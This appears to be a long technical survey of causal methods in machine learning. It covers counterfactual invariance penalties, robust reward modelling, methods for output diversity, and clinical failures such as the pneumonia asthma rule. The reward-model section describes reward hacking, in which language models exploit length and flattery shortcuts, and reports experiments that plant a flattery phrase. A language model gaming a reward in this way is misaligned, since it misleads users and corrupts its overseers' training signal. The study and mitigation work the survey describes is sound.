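An edited pair teaches a model that the changed words matter and the unchanged words don't. The second lesson is true only if the edits together change everything that matters, which is why their variety affects accuracy so much, at least in these experiments. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) offers some support from sentiment classification. In that study, a language model made larger and more varied changes than a minimal edit allows. In some settings, training on these looser versions gave better results than training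 on edits made by people.

### A penalty instead of edits

Veitch and colleagues showed how to pursue the same goal without writing any edits, provided that the dataset records the irrelevant factor. Call this factor Z, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

In the film review, Z might be the genre, and changing Sandler to Grant should not change the prediction. Nobody observes both versions of a real review, so this condition can't be checked directly. But it implies a statistical pattern that can be checked, and training can penalise departures from it. Unlike IRM, this approach needs only one training environment.

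The pattern depends on the causal direction. Predicting whether a film review is positive is an anti-causal task, because the reviewer's opinion produces the text. Suppose that 80% of comedy reviews and 40% of horror reviews are positive, and that an invariant predictor correctly classifies 90% of positive and 90% of negative reviews in each genre. Predicting whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful is a causal task. Suppose that half of all product reviews are detailed, and that a predictor labels all the detailed ones helpful and no others. In this example, most favourable reviews are of books, whose buyers vote generously. Shoppers vote 90% of detailed favourable reviews and 50% of brief ones helpful, compared with 60% of detailed critical reviews and 20% of brief ones.

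| Share that the invariant predictor marks as positive or helpful | Comedies | Horror films | Favourable product reviews | Critical product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among all reviews | 74% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Among reviews that really are positive or helpful | 90% | 90% | 64% | 75% |

For film reviews, an invariant predictor's predictions match between genres only within each true label. For product reviews, they match only when compared across all the reviews, because a brief review can still earn a helpful vote from a generous reader. Veitch and colleagues therefore use two penalties. The conditional penalty compares predictions for different values of Z within each label, and suits anti-causal tasks. The marginal penalty compares them over all the examples, and suits causal tasks in which a hidden confounder links Z to the label. If the link comes from how the examples were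 selected, a causal task may need the conditional penalty. Using the wrong one penalises a predictor that is already invariant.

Even the right penalty can't guarantee invariance. When the actor changes, a predictor could raise its score for half the reviews and lower it for the other half, leaving the overall distribution of scores the same.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that invariance can help under distribution shift if the shift changes only the non-causal association between Z and the label, and not the causal relations or the frequency of each label. In an anti-causal task, the invariant predictor with the lowest error in training is then also the best invariant predictor in the new environment. A causal task needs further conditions. For example, any confounder that links Z to the label must add to the effect of the text without altering that effect.

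A predictor that isn't invariant may still do better. An enthusiastic shopper may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers everywhere find more helpful. A predictor invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail too. Veitch and colleagues show that the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case error if Z has no useful effects of this kind and the data cover enough combinations of Z and the label.

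Their experiments with BERT are consistent with the theory. In one, the label was whether readers found an Amazon review helpful, and Z was whether the review was favourable. They set the share of favourable reviews labelled helpful at 30% in training and at up to 80% in the test environments. At 80%, the model trained in the ordinary way did worse than chance. The marginal penalty improved accuracy in the shifted environments and slightly reduced it in the training environment. On an anti-causal task, a model trained with the same penalty was more sensitive to changes in sentiment than one trained without any penalty.

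### Reward models and the penalty

A reward model gives a score to each answer that a language model produces. To train one, developers show people two answers to the same question and record which they prefer. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is modelled as

1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)),

so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of one point means 73%. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, such as favouring long answers or ones that flatter the user, the language model will learn to exploit it. This is known as reward hacking.

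In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at Meta and the University of Chicago apply Veitch and colleagues' penalties to reward models. For length, they group answers by word count and penalise differences between the groups' score distributions. They compare the groups either across all answers (the unconditional version) or separately for preferred and rejected answers (the conditional version).

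To test for flattery, they used prompts in which the user suggested an answer and expressed doubt about it. They planted a shortcut by opening the preferred answer with "Yes, you are right." 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20% of the time. After training Llama-3 8B with each reward model, they sampled 50 answers per prompt and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. This share was 92.7% with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

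These figures show that the penalty weakens a planted shortcut, but they are weak evidence about flattery in the usual sense, because the user's suggestion in the prompt template was always correct and agreeing with it was truthful. The measure is also coarse, since a model that used the phrase in 49 of 50 answers would not count.

Wang and colleagues report that their method achieves a better trade-off between answer length and quality than an ordinary reward model with an explicit length penalty. When they strengthened their own penalty, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher. Whether this is an improvement depends on why people preferred the longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that part of the link between length and reward reflects real content. A penalty that makes scores independent of length removes that part too, just as making a classifier ignore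 enthusiasm removes useful detail from a product review.

The penalty can also reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained review classifiers on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as music. The table gives results for IMDB reviews that mention the concept. A bias of zero would mean that mentioning the concept does not affect the prediction.

| Concept | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, conditional | Accuracy, unconditional | Bias, ordinary | Bias, conditional | Bias, unconditional |
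|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 74.0% | 55.7% | 88.4% | 13.5 | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| Acting | 71.8% | 60.6% | 86.2% | −20.9 | −7.7 | −13.2 |
| Comedy | 75.8% | 56.4% | 89.5% | 20.1 | 8.0 | 12.4 |

The conditional penalty gave the lowest bias, but its accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, and a model that guessed at random would have no bias. On Yelp reviews, however, the same penalty raised accuracy to between 97% and 99% and nearly eliminated the bias. Wang and colleagues leave the reasons for this trade-off to future work, so for now a developer has to try both versions.

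### Reward models and edited answers

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, return to editing the data. Their method, called Crome, adds two kinds of example to UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preferences that come from GPT-4's ratings of the answers rather than from people:

- **Causal pairs.** Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model from Google, names five attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. The better version gets the preferred label.
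- **Neutral pairs.** Two answers to one question appear under an unrelated question, and the label is a tie. Neither answer is now relevant, so the reward model should not prefer the longer or better formatted one.

A filter removes the pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets right with confidence, leaving a training set about 3.5 times its original size. The main comparison is with RRM, an earlier method that adds a similar amount of data by pairing questions with answers to other questions. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. reWordBench repeats the test after changing the text in ways that should not matter, such as paraphrasing it or adding punctuation. The table gives accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly.

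| Method | New preferences from the training source | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome scored about a point lower than RRM on in-distribution accuracy, but 5.3 and 8.0 points higher on the two benchmarks. Most of the RewardBench gain came from questions about safety and reasoning. Across six combinations of language model and reward model type, Crome's average lead over RRM on RewardBench ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points, though it scored lower than RRM on the harder chat questions in three of the six.

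RRM adds about as much data as Crome, so it is close to the control group that Kaushik and colleagues lacked. The comparison still isn't fully controlled, because Crome also benefits from using Gemini to identify what makes an answer good. When Srivastava and colleagues used Gemma-3-27B to write the edits, Crome's lead over RRM fell to 2.6 points on RewardBench and 3.2 on reWordBench. The method therefore works without a very strong editor, as they suggest, but about half of the gain seems to depend on the editor.

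Crome reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it. In a safety test, a language model wrote several answers to each harmful request, and the reward model picked one. When choosing from 32 answers, Crome picked a harmful one 39.4% of the time and RRM 41.7%. When choosing from only two, Crome picked a harmful one 32.2% of the time, so its selections got worse with more answers.

The main experiments don't measure length or flattery bias separately. No outside group appears to have reproduced Crome's results, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated Wang and colleagues' tests. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench from its published description because the original had not been released, so their scores may not be comparable with those in other papers.

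*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives more direct evidence on length. It separates a reward model's internal features into causal and non-causal parts. The model's average score for preferred answers to mathematical problems hardly changed with length (standard deviation of 0.03 across the length groups). The paper also includes a test for flattery.

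Correcting one bias at a time may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Beigi and colleagues in which a language model trained to exploit only one bias, either length or flattery, also became worse on the other. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), judging by its title, applies the invariance goal to language models themselves.

### When a language model writes the edits

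A language model can easily produce hundreds of thousands of edits, but they vary only along the attributes it is asked to change. Crome uses five, and Joshi and He's analysis suggests that a reward model could learn to neglect a sixth that also matters. Crome's main experiments compare different neutral pairs and different editors, but not different numbers of attributes.

Each edit may also change more than it should. An answer rewritten to be clearer or more complete will often be longer, and labelling it as better then rewards length too. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that language models can't isolate attributes perfectly. Their theorem that the method can recover the true causes of quality assumes that the edits are perfect and that the causal attributes don't affect the shortcuts. The second assumption fails when added detail makes an answer longer.

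The neutral pairs are meant to correct this, and every version of Crome that included them did better than the version trained on causal pairs alone. They train the reward model not to favour length when both answers are irrelevant. The model could still favour length when the answers are relevant, so the correction depends on the training generalising to those cases. The best kind of neutral pair varied with the benchmark. Pairing answers with unrelated questions gave the highest score on RewardBench, while rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one gave the highest on reWordBench.

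The editor's own biases are harder to detect. If a language model treats flattery as helpfulness, it may name "supportive tone" as a cause of quality and write edits that reward it. *C2* (2026) reports a related problem, in which a reward model that reasoned before giving its verdict became less accurate when it also used rubrics (written criteria for judging an answer) that it had written itself. Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers check each label in their edited sentence pairs. A similar check on a sample of machine-written edits would show how often the label is right, and whether length or tone changed along with the intended attribute.

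## Whether causal methods make outputs more diverse

There is limited evidence that causal structure makes outputs more diverse, and the clearest recent gains in diversity come from methods that are not presented as causal. Removing the shortcuts from a reward model may improve a language model's answers without making them more varied. Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, note that training a model to maximise a reward can narrow its outputs to a few high-scoring kinds. Some researchers have used causal ideas to generate more varied images, and others have trained sets of models that disagree to find one that transfers.

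### Measuring diversity

The simplest measures compare a model's outputs with one another. For text, one can calculate the share of three-word sequences that are unique, or turn each output into a vector and average the distances between pairs. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct items a set contains, so ten near-copies score about 1. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. All of these measures can be high for nonsense, since random strings of words differ greatly from one another.

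In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) therefore prefer two measures that compare a model's outputs with real data. Precision is the share of outputs that could plausibly be real data, and recall (or coverage) is the share of the real data's variety that the model reproduces. A model can raise its precision by keeping to its safest outputs, but this lowers its recall.

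The usual way to get more variety from a language model is to raise its temperature, t. Sampling at temperature t means raising each word's probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a story has ten acceptable opening words, all equally common in human writing, and the vocabulary contains 10,000 other words that make no sense there. The model gives five of the acceptable words a probability of 18% each and the other five 1.8% each, and spreads the last 1% evenly over the nonsense words. For recall, a word counts as fully covered if the model uses it at least half as often as people do. Below that threshold, its coverage falls in proportion to how often the model uses it.

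| Temperature | Entropy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 bits | 99% | 68% |
| 1.2 | 3.9 bits | 93% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 7.4 bits | 66% | 73% |
| 2 | 11.8 bits | 22% | 44% |

As the temperature increases, entropy keeps rising, but recall peaks early and then falls below its starting value. Each nonsense word is very unlikely at first, but there are so many of them that a high temperature gives them most of the probability. Verine and colleagues prove that recall eventually falls under mild conditions, for example when acceptable words are a small part of the vocabulary. They propose training the model for recall and then lowering the temperature when quality matters more. Their new training losses increased recall in most of their experiments.

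### Image generators built from separate mechanisms

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built an image generator from separate causal mechanisms, with one module for an object's shape, one for its texture and one for the background. A fixed formula combines them at each pixel:

image = m × texture + (1 − m) × background

The shape module produces m, which is close to 1 inside the object and close to 0 outside it. During training, all three modules receive the same class label, such as "ostrich", and together they must reproduce a picture made by BigGAN, an existing image generator. Additional losses train the texture module to fill its picture with patches of the object and the background module to remove the object.

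After training, each module can receive a different label. One published example combines the shape of red wine with the texture of carbonara and the background of a baseball scene. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the three modules can receive a billion combinations of labels. A more conventional generator is limited to the combinations in its training data. If every zero in the training set is red, a standard variational autoencoder can't produce a green one.

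Sauer and Geiger used the recombined images to train classifiers to recognise shape while texture and background varied at random. They tested this method on three datasets of handwritten digits in which colour or texture predicted the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Training | One colour cue | Two colour cues | Texture cues |
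|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Plus ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Plus recombined images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| IRM, best result | 59.8% | 78.9% | 76.8% |

Extra generated images hardly helped when they kept the original combinations of shape and other cues (second row), so the gain came from breaking the link between them. The comparison with IRM is less fair, because IRM had to infer the stable cue from differences between environments, whereas Sauer and Geiger specified in advance that it was shape.

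The gains were much smaller on ImageNet photographs, where adding recombined images lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 74.0%. Sauer and Geiger measured reliance on backgrounds using a nine-class version of ImageNet in which other researchers had pasted objects onto new backgrounds.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With recombined images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Background from the same class | 86.2% | 83.4% |
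| Background from a random class | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| Difference between the last two | 7.3 points | 3.3 points |

The classifier became less dependent on backgrounds. The gap in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds shrank by 4.0 points, but 2.8 points came from lower accuracy on matching backgrounds and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on random ones.

Separating the modules also made the images less realistic. On the Inception Score, which is higher for images that are recognisable and varied, Sauer and Geiger's generator scored 130.2 when all three modules had the same label, compared with 202.9 for BigGAN. Without the texture loss or the background loss, the score rose to between 195 and 199, but the modules no longer separated the object from its background.

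Sauer and Geiger did not score the diversity of the recombined images, because the standard measures don't apply to pictures so unlike natural photographs. The average distance between the images would probably be large. Their recall might be no better than BigGAN's, since recall measures how much of a set of real photographs the generated images cover, and no real photograph shows wine with the texture of carbonara.

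The method also needs a person to specify the three factors and how they combine. Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that this fails for scenes with several objects and for medical images, which often have no clear foreground. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) calls the approach computationally demanding and hard to generalise. Sauer and Geiger trained their model in 12 hours on one graphics card, but only by starting from a trained BigGAN, which had taken up to 48 hours to train on 512 processor cores.

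### Sampling among causal explanations

Sauer and Geiger assumed that they knew the causal structure. In *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation Under Unobserved Confounding*, Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026) instead consider the case where a hidden confounder leaves several causal models that fit the same images equally well. Their method, CAUVADE, tries to produce a range of these models rather than choosing one.

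The main example uses pictures of the digits 0 and 1 on green or blue backgrounds. A hidden variable influences both the digit and the colour. 54% of the pictures show a 1, and 42% of all pictures show a 1 on blue, so 78% of the 1s have a blue background. The causal question is how often the background would be blue if someone set the digit to 1 in every picture.

The data don't determine the exact answer. The pictures that already show a 1 would stay as they are, so at least 42% would be blue. Anywhere from none to all of the 46% that show a 0 could also turn out blue. The answer is therefore between 42% and 88%, a range known as the Manski bounds. Chen and colleagues know the true figure is 60% because they built the dataset.

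CAUVADE represents the hidden confounder as a choice among K components. To generate a picture of a 1, it draws a component at random, draws the other hidden variables, fixes the digit at 1 and renders the result. Training minimises

D − γ·H

D, the misfit, combines the error in reconstructing the images, the error in predicting the digit from the hidden variables, and a penalty that keeps those variables close to an assumed distribution. H is the average entropy of the model's assignment of images to components. It is 0 if every image clearly belongs to one component and log K if every image could equally belong to any of the K components. When the entropy weight γ is 0, repeated training runs give nearly the same answer. A larger γ rewards less certain assignments, which moves the model to a different explanation of the data. Chen and colleagues train one model for each of several values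 of γ and keep the models that still fit held-out data.

They prove that a small γ changes the causal predictions while barely worsening the fit. The misfit D is at its minimum when γ is 0, so near 0 it rises only with the square of γ, while the predicted images change in proportion to γ. If γ is ten times smaller, the predictions change ten times less and D rises a hundred times less. The proof covers only values of γ close to 0, but the experiments use values up to 100.

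The table gives the estimated share of pictures with a blue background or, for photographs of celebrities, with heavy make-up.

| Attribute set to | Manski bounds | True share | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 28–82% | 40% | 57% | 54% | 49% | 72% |
| Digit 1 | 42–88% | 60% | 61% | 56% | 54% | 83% |
| "Not young" | 26–73% | 33% | 42% | 57% | 48% | 40% |
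| "Young" | 14–67% | 46% | 44% | 51% | 48% | 39% |

Varying γ spreads the estimates far more than retraining with different random starts did for the competing methods. But in the first and third rows the true share lies outside the spread, so someone who treated the four models as the full range of possibilities would have ruled out the right answer in two of the four cases. Chen and colleagues say that the method doesn't guarantee complete coverage and that γ can't be read as the strength of the confounding.

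The number of components also affects the range. For the two digits, they trained models with 2, 4 and 6 components at many values of γ and recorded the spread of the estimates that fell within the Manski bounds.

| Components | Estimates within the bounds | Range for digit 0 (width) | Range for digit 1 (width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 of 28 | 0.500–0.667 (0.167) | 0.494–0.665 (0.171) |
| 4 | 26 of 28 | 0.392–0.744 (0.352) | 0.462–0.745 (0.283) |
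| 6 | 28 of 28 | 0.593–0.808 (0.216) | 0.504–0.682 (0.178) |

Going from two components to four roughly doubled the range for digit 0, but the range narrowed again with six. Only the four-component range includes the true value of 0.40, and it barely does. The hidden variable has two values, yet half the two-component estimates were outside the bounds, so matching the true number of confounder values doesn't guarantee estimates within them. Chen and colleagues advise trying several numbers of components and comparing the results. In practice, a user could compare the results' fit and spread but not their closeness to the truth.

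Staying within the bounds is also a weak test. In a version with four digits and three colours, all 12 estimates fell within the bounds at γ = 1, but the predicted mix of colours was almost the same for every digit. The predicted share of blue was always between 25% and 26%, while the true share ranged from 18% to 54%.

The models CAUVADE trains differ in their causal hypotheses. Each describes one way the world might respond to an intervention, and their disagreement indicates how much the data leave undetermined. This helps someone judge how far to trust a causal conclusion, but it is of little use to a designer who wants ten different pictures, because two models can disagree about how often the background is blue and still produce much the same pictures. Chen and colleagues did not measure recall or the distance between images. On chest X-rays they used the Fréchet inception distance,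 which reflects both realism and variety (lower is better). CAUVADE averaged 284, against 355 for a standard variational autoencoder, but its score got slightly worse as γ rose from 1 to 100.

### Training models to disagree

Hypothesis diversity can also improve accuracy. When a shortcut and a stable feature predict the training labels equally well, a model trained in the ordinary way tends to rely on whichever is simpler. An alternative is to train several models that rely on different features, then use a few labelled examples from the new environment to choose among them.

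Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their version DivDis. They train one network with several outputs, called heads, on labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new environment. The objective adds three terms:

- the prediction error of each head on the training data
- the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled data, multiplied by a weight
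- a penalty, with its own weight, on any head whose predictions on the unlabelled data depart from an expected mix of labels

The second term makes the heads differ. Suppose the training pictures show only cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled ones contain both animals on both backgrounds in equal numbers. A head that detects the animal and a head that detects the background then give statistically independent answers, so their mutual information is zero. Two heads that both detect the background share one bit. A head that reverses another's answers relies on the same feature and also shares one bit with it, which is why Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement.

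To choose a head, they ask for labels for the pictures on which the heads disagree most. One labelled picture of a cow on sand is enough to distinguish the two rules. Most experiments used 16 labels.

DivDis works well even when a shortcut always predicts the right answer in the training data. In one test, models learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using pictures where the background always matched the bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 82.4% for DivDis and 34.8% for two separately trained models. Using labels to choose the better of those two models gave only 36.0%, so the labels helped little when the models hadn't learned different rules. On tissue slides from a new hospital, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of the other methods that used unlabelled slides.

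The results were mixed when the shortcut was strong but imperfect. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy, DivDis had the highest worst-group accuracy on both the bird pictures (81.0%) and a set of celebrity photographs (55.0%). But when they chose settings by worst-group accuracy, another method, JTT, scored 81.1% on the photographs, while DivDis still scored 55.0%.

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains the models one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way. The second minimises its training error plus α times its agreement with the first model on unlabelled data from elsewhere. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the first of two classes, the agreement on one example is

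−log[ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ].

The expression in brackets is the chance that two independent guesses with these probabilities differ. The penalty is near zero when the models confidently disagree and very large when they confidently agree. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary model and of the better of two D-BAT models trained with unlabelled data from the test environment.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Ordinary | D-BAT |
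|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Planted, perfect in training | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digits joined to pictures of clothes | Planted, perfect in training | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Digits joined to pictures of vehicles | Planted, perfect in training | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | Strong | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | Natural | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Office-Home | Natural, if any | 50.4% | 51.1% |

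As with IRM, the gains are very large when researchers plant the shortcut and almost zero on Office-Home, a DomainBed dataset. The tissue slides are an encouraging exception. D-BAT reached 88.8% accuracy there even when the unlabelled slides came from a third hospital instead of the test hospital. But on the digits joined to vehicles, using unlabelled pictures of other objects reduced its accuracy from 73.3% to 58.0%.

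Pagliardini and colleagues prove that when two binary features are equally predictive, the second model will use the one that the first model ignored. The proof needs unlabelled examples in which the two features predict different labels. They also warn that poorly chosen unlabelled data can create a new shortcut. If the second model can easily distinguish the unlabelled pictures from the training ones, it can keep the first model's rule on the training pictures and reverse it on the unlabelled ones.

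*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that this dependence on the unlabelled data is a serious weakness. Each method works best on a particular mix of unlabelled data and can do much worse on others, and the best learning algorithm also changes with the unlabelled data. The two methods' objectives may explain this. If every unlabelled picture shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the animal rule and the background rule always give opposite answers, which D-BAT rewards but DivDis penalises as heavily as complete agreement. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, the data are ideal for DivDis, but half of the pictures push D-BAT's second model to contradict its training labels.

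The same paper concludes that diversification alone is not enough for good out-of-distribution accuracy, and that training more models does not solve these problems in practice. Lee and colleagues were more hopeful because 20 heads had covered the possible rules in a two-dimensional toy problem. A large network can fit its training data in far more ways, and most of them may not correspond to any feature a person would recognise.

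Neither method uses or estimates a causal graph. Lee and colleagues relate their work to causal inference because the training data can't show which cue to use, so some form of intervention is needed, which in their case means asking for a label. DivDis needs an example where the two cues predict different labels, much as IRM needs varied training environments and methods that use edited text need varied edits. The diversity is needed only until someone chooses a head, which leaves users with a single classifier.

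### Sampling a plan before generating

The recent methods that aim directly at varied outputs first choose what to produce, then produce it. Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, have a language model write several short outlines, each with its own tone, perspective and focus, and then one response per outline. In a second version, the model lists dimensions and possible values for each, such as "satirical" or "earnest" for tone, and a program picks combinations that differ on as many dimensions as possible.

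They report more diverse outputs than earlier methods, at comparable quality, on five kinds of open-ended task and with four language models. Earlier methods either relied on random sampling or gave the model a starting string that was random and unrelated to what the response should contain.

Zhang and colleagues also define a transmission score, the share of the variety in the outlines that survives in the responses. Eight equally likely outlines have 3 bits of variety. If a reader could tell from the finished story only which half of the list its outline came from, 1 bit would have survived and the score would be one third. Their practical estimate is harder to interpret because it divides the surviving information by the length of the response and the original information by the length of the outline. If all 3 bits of a 6-token outline survived in a 600-token story, the estimate would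 be 0.01 instead of 1.

Triaridis and colleagues draw the variety from real examples. Their method, Mine–Sample–Render (MSR), uses a language model to compare small groups of examples and list the attributes on which they differ. It then labels the whole collection with these attributes, estimates how often they occur together, samples a combination and uses a generator to produce an example with that combination.

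They tested this on weather reports for ten cities, where they knew which conditions had occurred. When asked for reports, a language model tended to repeat each city's typical weather and covered only 21% of the real combinations of conditions. Including all the source reports in the request raised coverage to 24%, and MSR raised it to 68%. Sampling from the true list of attributes gave 83%, so most of MSR's shortfall would remain even with perfect attributes.

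The gains extended to other tasks but varied in size. For web pages written by GPT-5.5, the Vendi score of ten screenshots rose from 2.4 to 4.1. When Kimi K2.6 wrote the pages, attributes from one collection of pages raised the score from 3.2 to 4.1, but attributes from another barely changed it. In simulations of people asking for help with code, MSR covered more of the real range of behaviour with all five language models tested. Giving the simulator an invented persona, a common way to add variety, reduced coverage for four of the five.

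### What causal structure adds

Like Sauer and Geiger's modular image generator, MSR chooses values for several attributes and then renders the combination. MSR samples attributes that tend to occur together in real examples, so its outputs stay plausible, whereas Sauer and Geiger's generator picks each one independently and produces combinations that nobody has photographed. Zhang and colleagues' second version also favours unusual combinations, though they don't call its dimensions causes. Much of the variety therefore seems to come from choosing attribute values explicitly, which doesn't require knowing what causes what.

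Causal structure matters when someone wants to change one attribute and let the others respond as they would in reality. With Chen and colleagues' digits, a method that matched the collection would put 78% of its 1s on blue. That is correct for producing more pictures like the originals, but setting the digit to 1 would put 60% on blue, and sampling from the observed combinations would never reveal that figure. A causal graph could also show which attributes can vary freely and which must follow from others. Sauer and Geiger's model doesn't show this because it has no arrows between shape, texture and background.

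Nobody appears to have compared causal and non-causal methods on output diversity. Zhang and colleagues tested their outlines against other ways of prompting or sampling, and Triaridis and colleagues tested their method mainly against plain prompts and personas. Chen and colleagues included another causal generator, but they measured the spread of causal estimates. A fair test would give the same generator the same list of attributes and change only how it samples them, using a causal graph, observed frequencies or independent draws. It would then compare precision and recall.

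## Evidence from clinical use

Medicine has some of the best-documented cases of models that failed, or nearly failed, because conditions differed from those in their training data. Causal reasoning explains these cases well, but they offer little evidence that a causal training method would have prevented the failures. Most of the successful repairs relied on doctors' knowledge or better-balanced data.

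### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. The records listed 46 findings per patient, including age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma.

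*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method in the project, which learned if-then rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below the average. Caruana (2017) later added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, these patients' risk of death would have been much higher than average.

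The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) The team still considered the network too risky to use, because it had presumably also learned the asthma pattern and nobody could see what else it had learned. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the pattern as well but let them correct the weight on asthma by hand. This was a near miss, because the team noticed the problem before using the network on patients.

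The account of the rule comes from Caruana and colleagues, writing about 20 years later. For the rule learner, they cite *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), but that paper does not contain the rule. They did find the same pattern when they fitted a new model to the same 14,199 patients. Their model adds up separate risk scores for each finding and for ten pairs of findings, so a doctor can inspect, remove or redraw any score. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

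### Predicting a death and choosing a treatment

The asthma case involves two problems that need different remedies. The invented risks of death in the table help to separate them.

| Patients | Intensive care | Ordinary ward | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| Without asthma | not used | 11% | 14% |

Suppose that hospitals send everyone with asthma to intensive care and everyone else to an ordinary ward, and that a model trained on their records predicts a risk of 6% for patients with asthma and 11% for the rest. Both predictions are correct while the policy lasts. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, calls such a finding "not necessarily right or wrong". An insurer could use it to work out how much money to set aside.

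One problem is that hospitals can change their policy. If intensive care fills up and they start treating asthma patients on ordinary wards, those patients' risk rises to 15% while the model still predicts 6%. This is concept shift, and retraining on new records would correct the model's predictions.

The other problem arises when a hospital uses the predictions to decide who goes home. The model ranks asthma patients as the safest group, so the hospital sends them home, where their risk is 30%. This decision can be wrong even if hospital care stays the same. It should depend on how much risk a patient avoids by staying in hospital, which is 24 percentage points with asthma and 3 without. More hospital records would not reveal this difference, because they contain nobody treated at home. Records would reveal it only after the hospital had used the model to send patients home and some had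 died as a result.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this gap. They assumed that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which fails for patients with asthma. They considered it unethical to assign patients to home or hospital at random, and planned to use records of patients whom doctors had chosen to treat at home. If doctors mainly chose the mildest cases for home treatment, severity could be a hidden confounder in these records and make home treatment look safer than it is.

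Restricting the model to causal features would not have solved either problem, because asthma is a cause of the outcome. It makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also leads to better treatment. The worst-case theorem requires all the direct causes of death, including the care the patient receives, which nobody knows at admission. Methods that search for stable relations, such as invariant causal prediction and IRM, could also have kept the asthma rule if every hospital treated asthma patients the same way. Deleting the asthma column would have raised these patients' predicted risk to at most 11% in the example, still far below 30%. Doctors could correct the model because they knew why asthma appeared to lower the risk and what would happen without treatment.

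Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods, two of which searched for causal structure. One of these kept nine of the 46 findings and the other kept six. The death rate among patients whom each method predicted to survive differed by no more than one percentage point between any two methods. The test patients were a random sample from the same hospitals and years as the training patients, so the comparison couldn't reveal either problem. Cooper and colleagues also noted that several causal graphs can fit the same records equally well. This matters for predicting the effects of treatments but not for predicting deaths.

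### A new record system

A hospital can also disrupt a model by changing how it records care. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record system in its intensive-care units. The code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045, and other measurements changed codes too. Researchers often use this hospital's data, known as MIMIC-III. The public version hides the dates, so they had been mixing the years together in training and testing.

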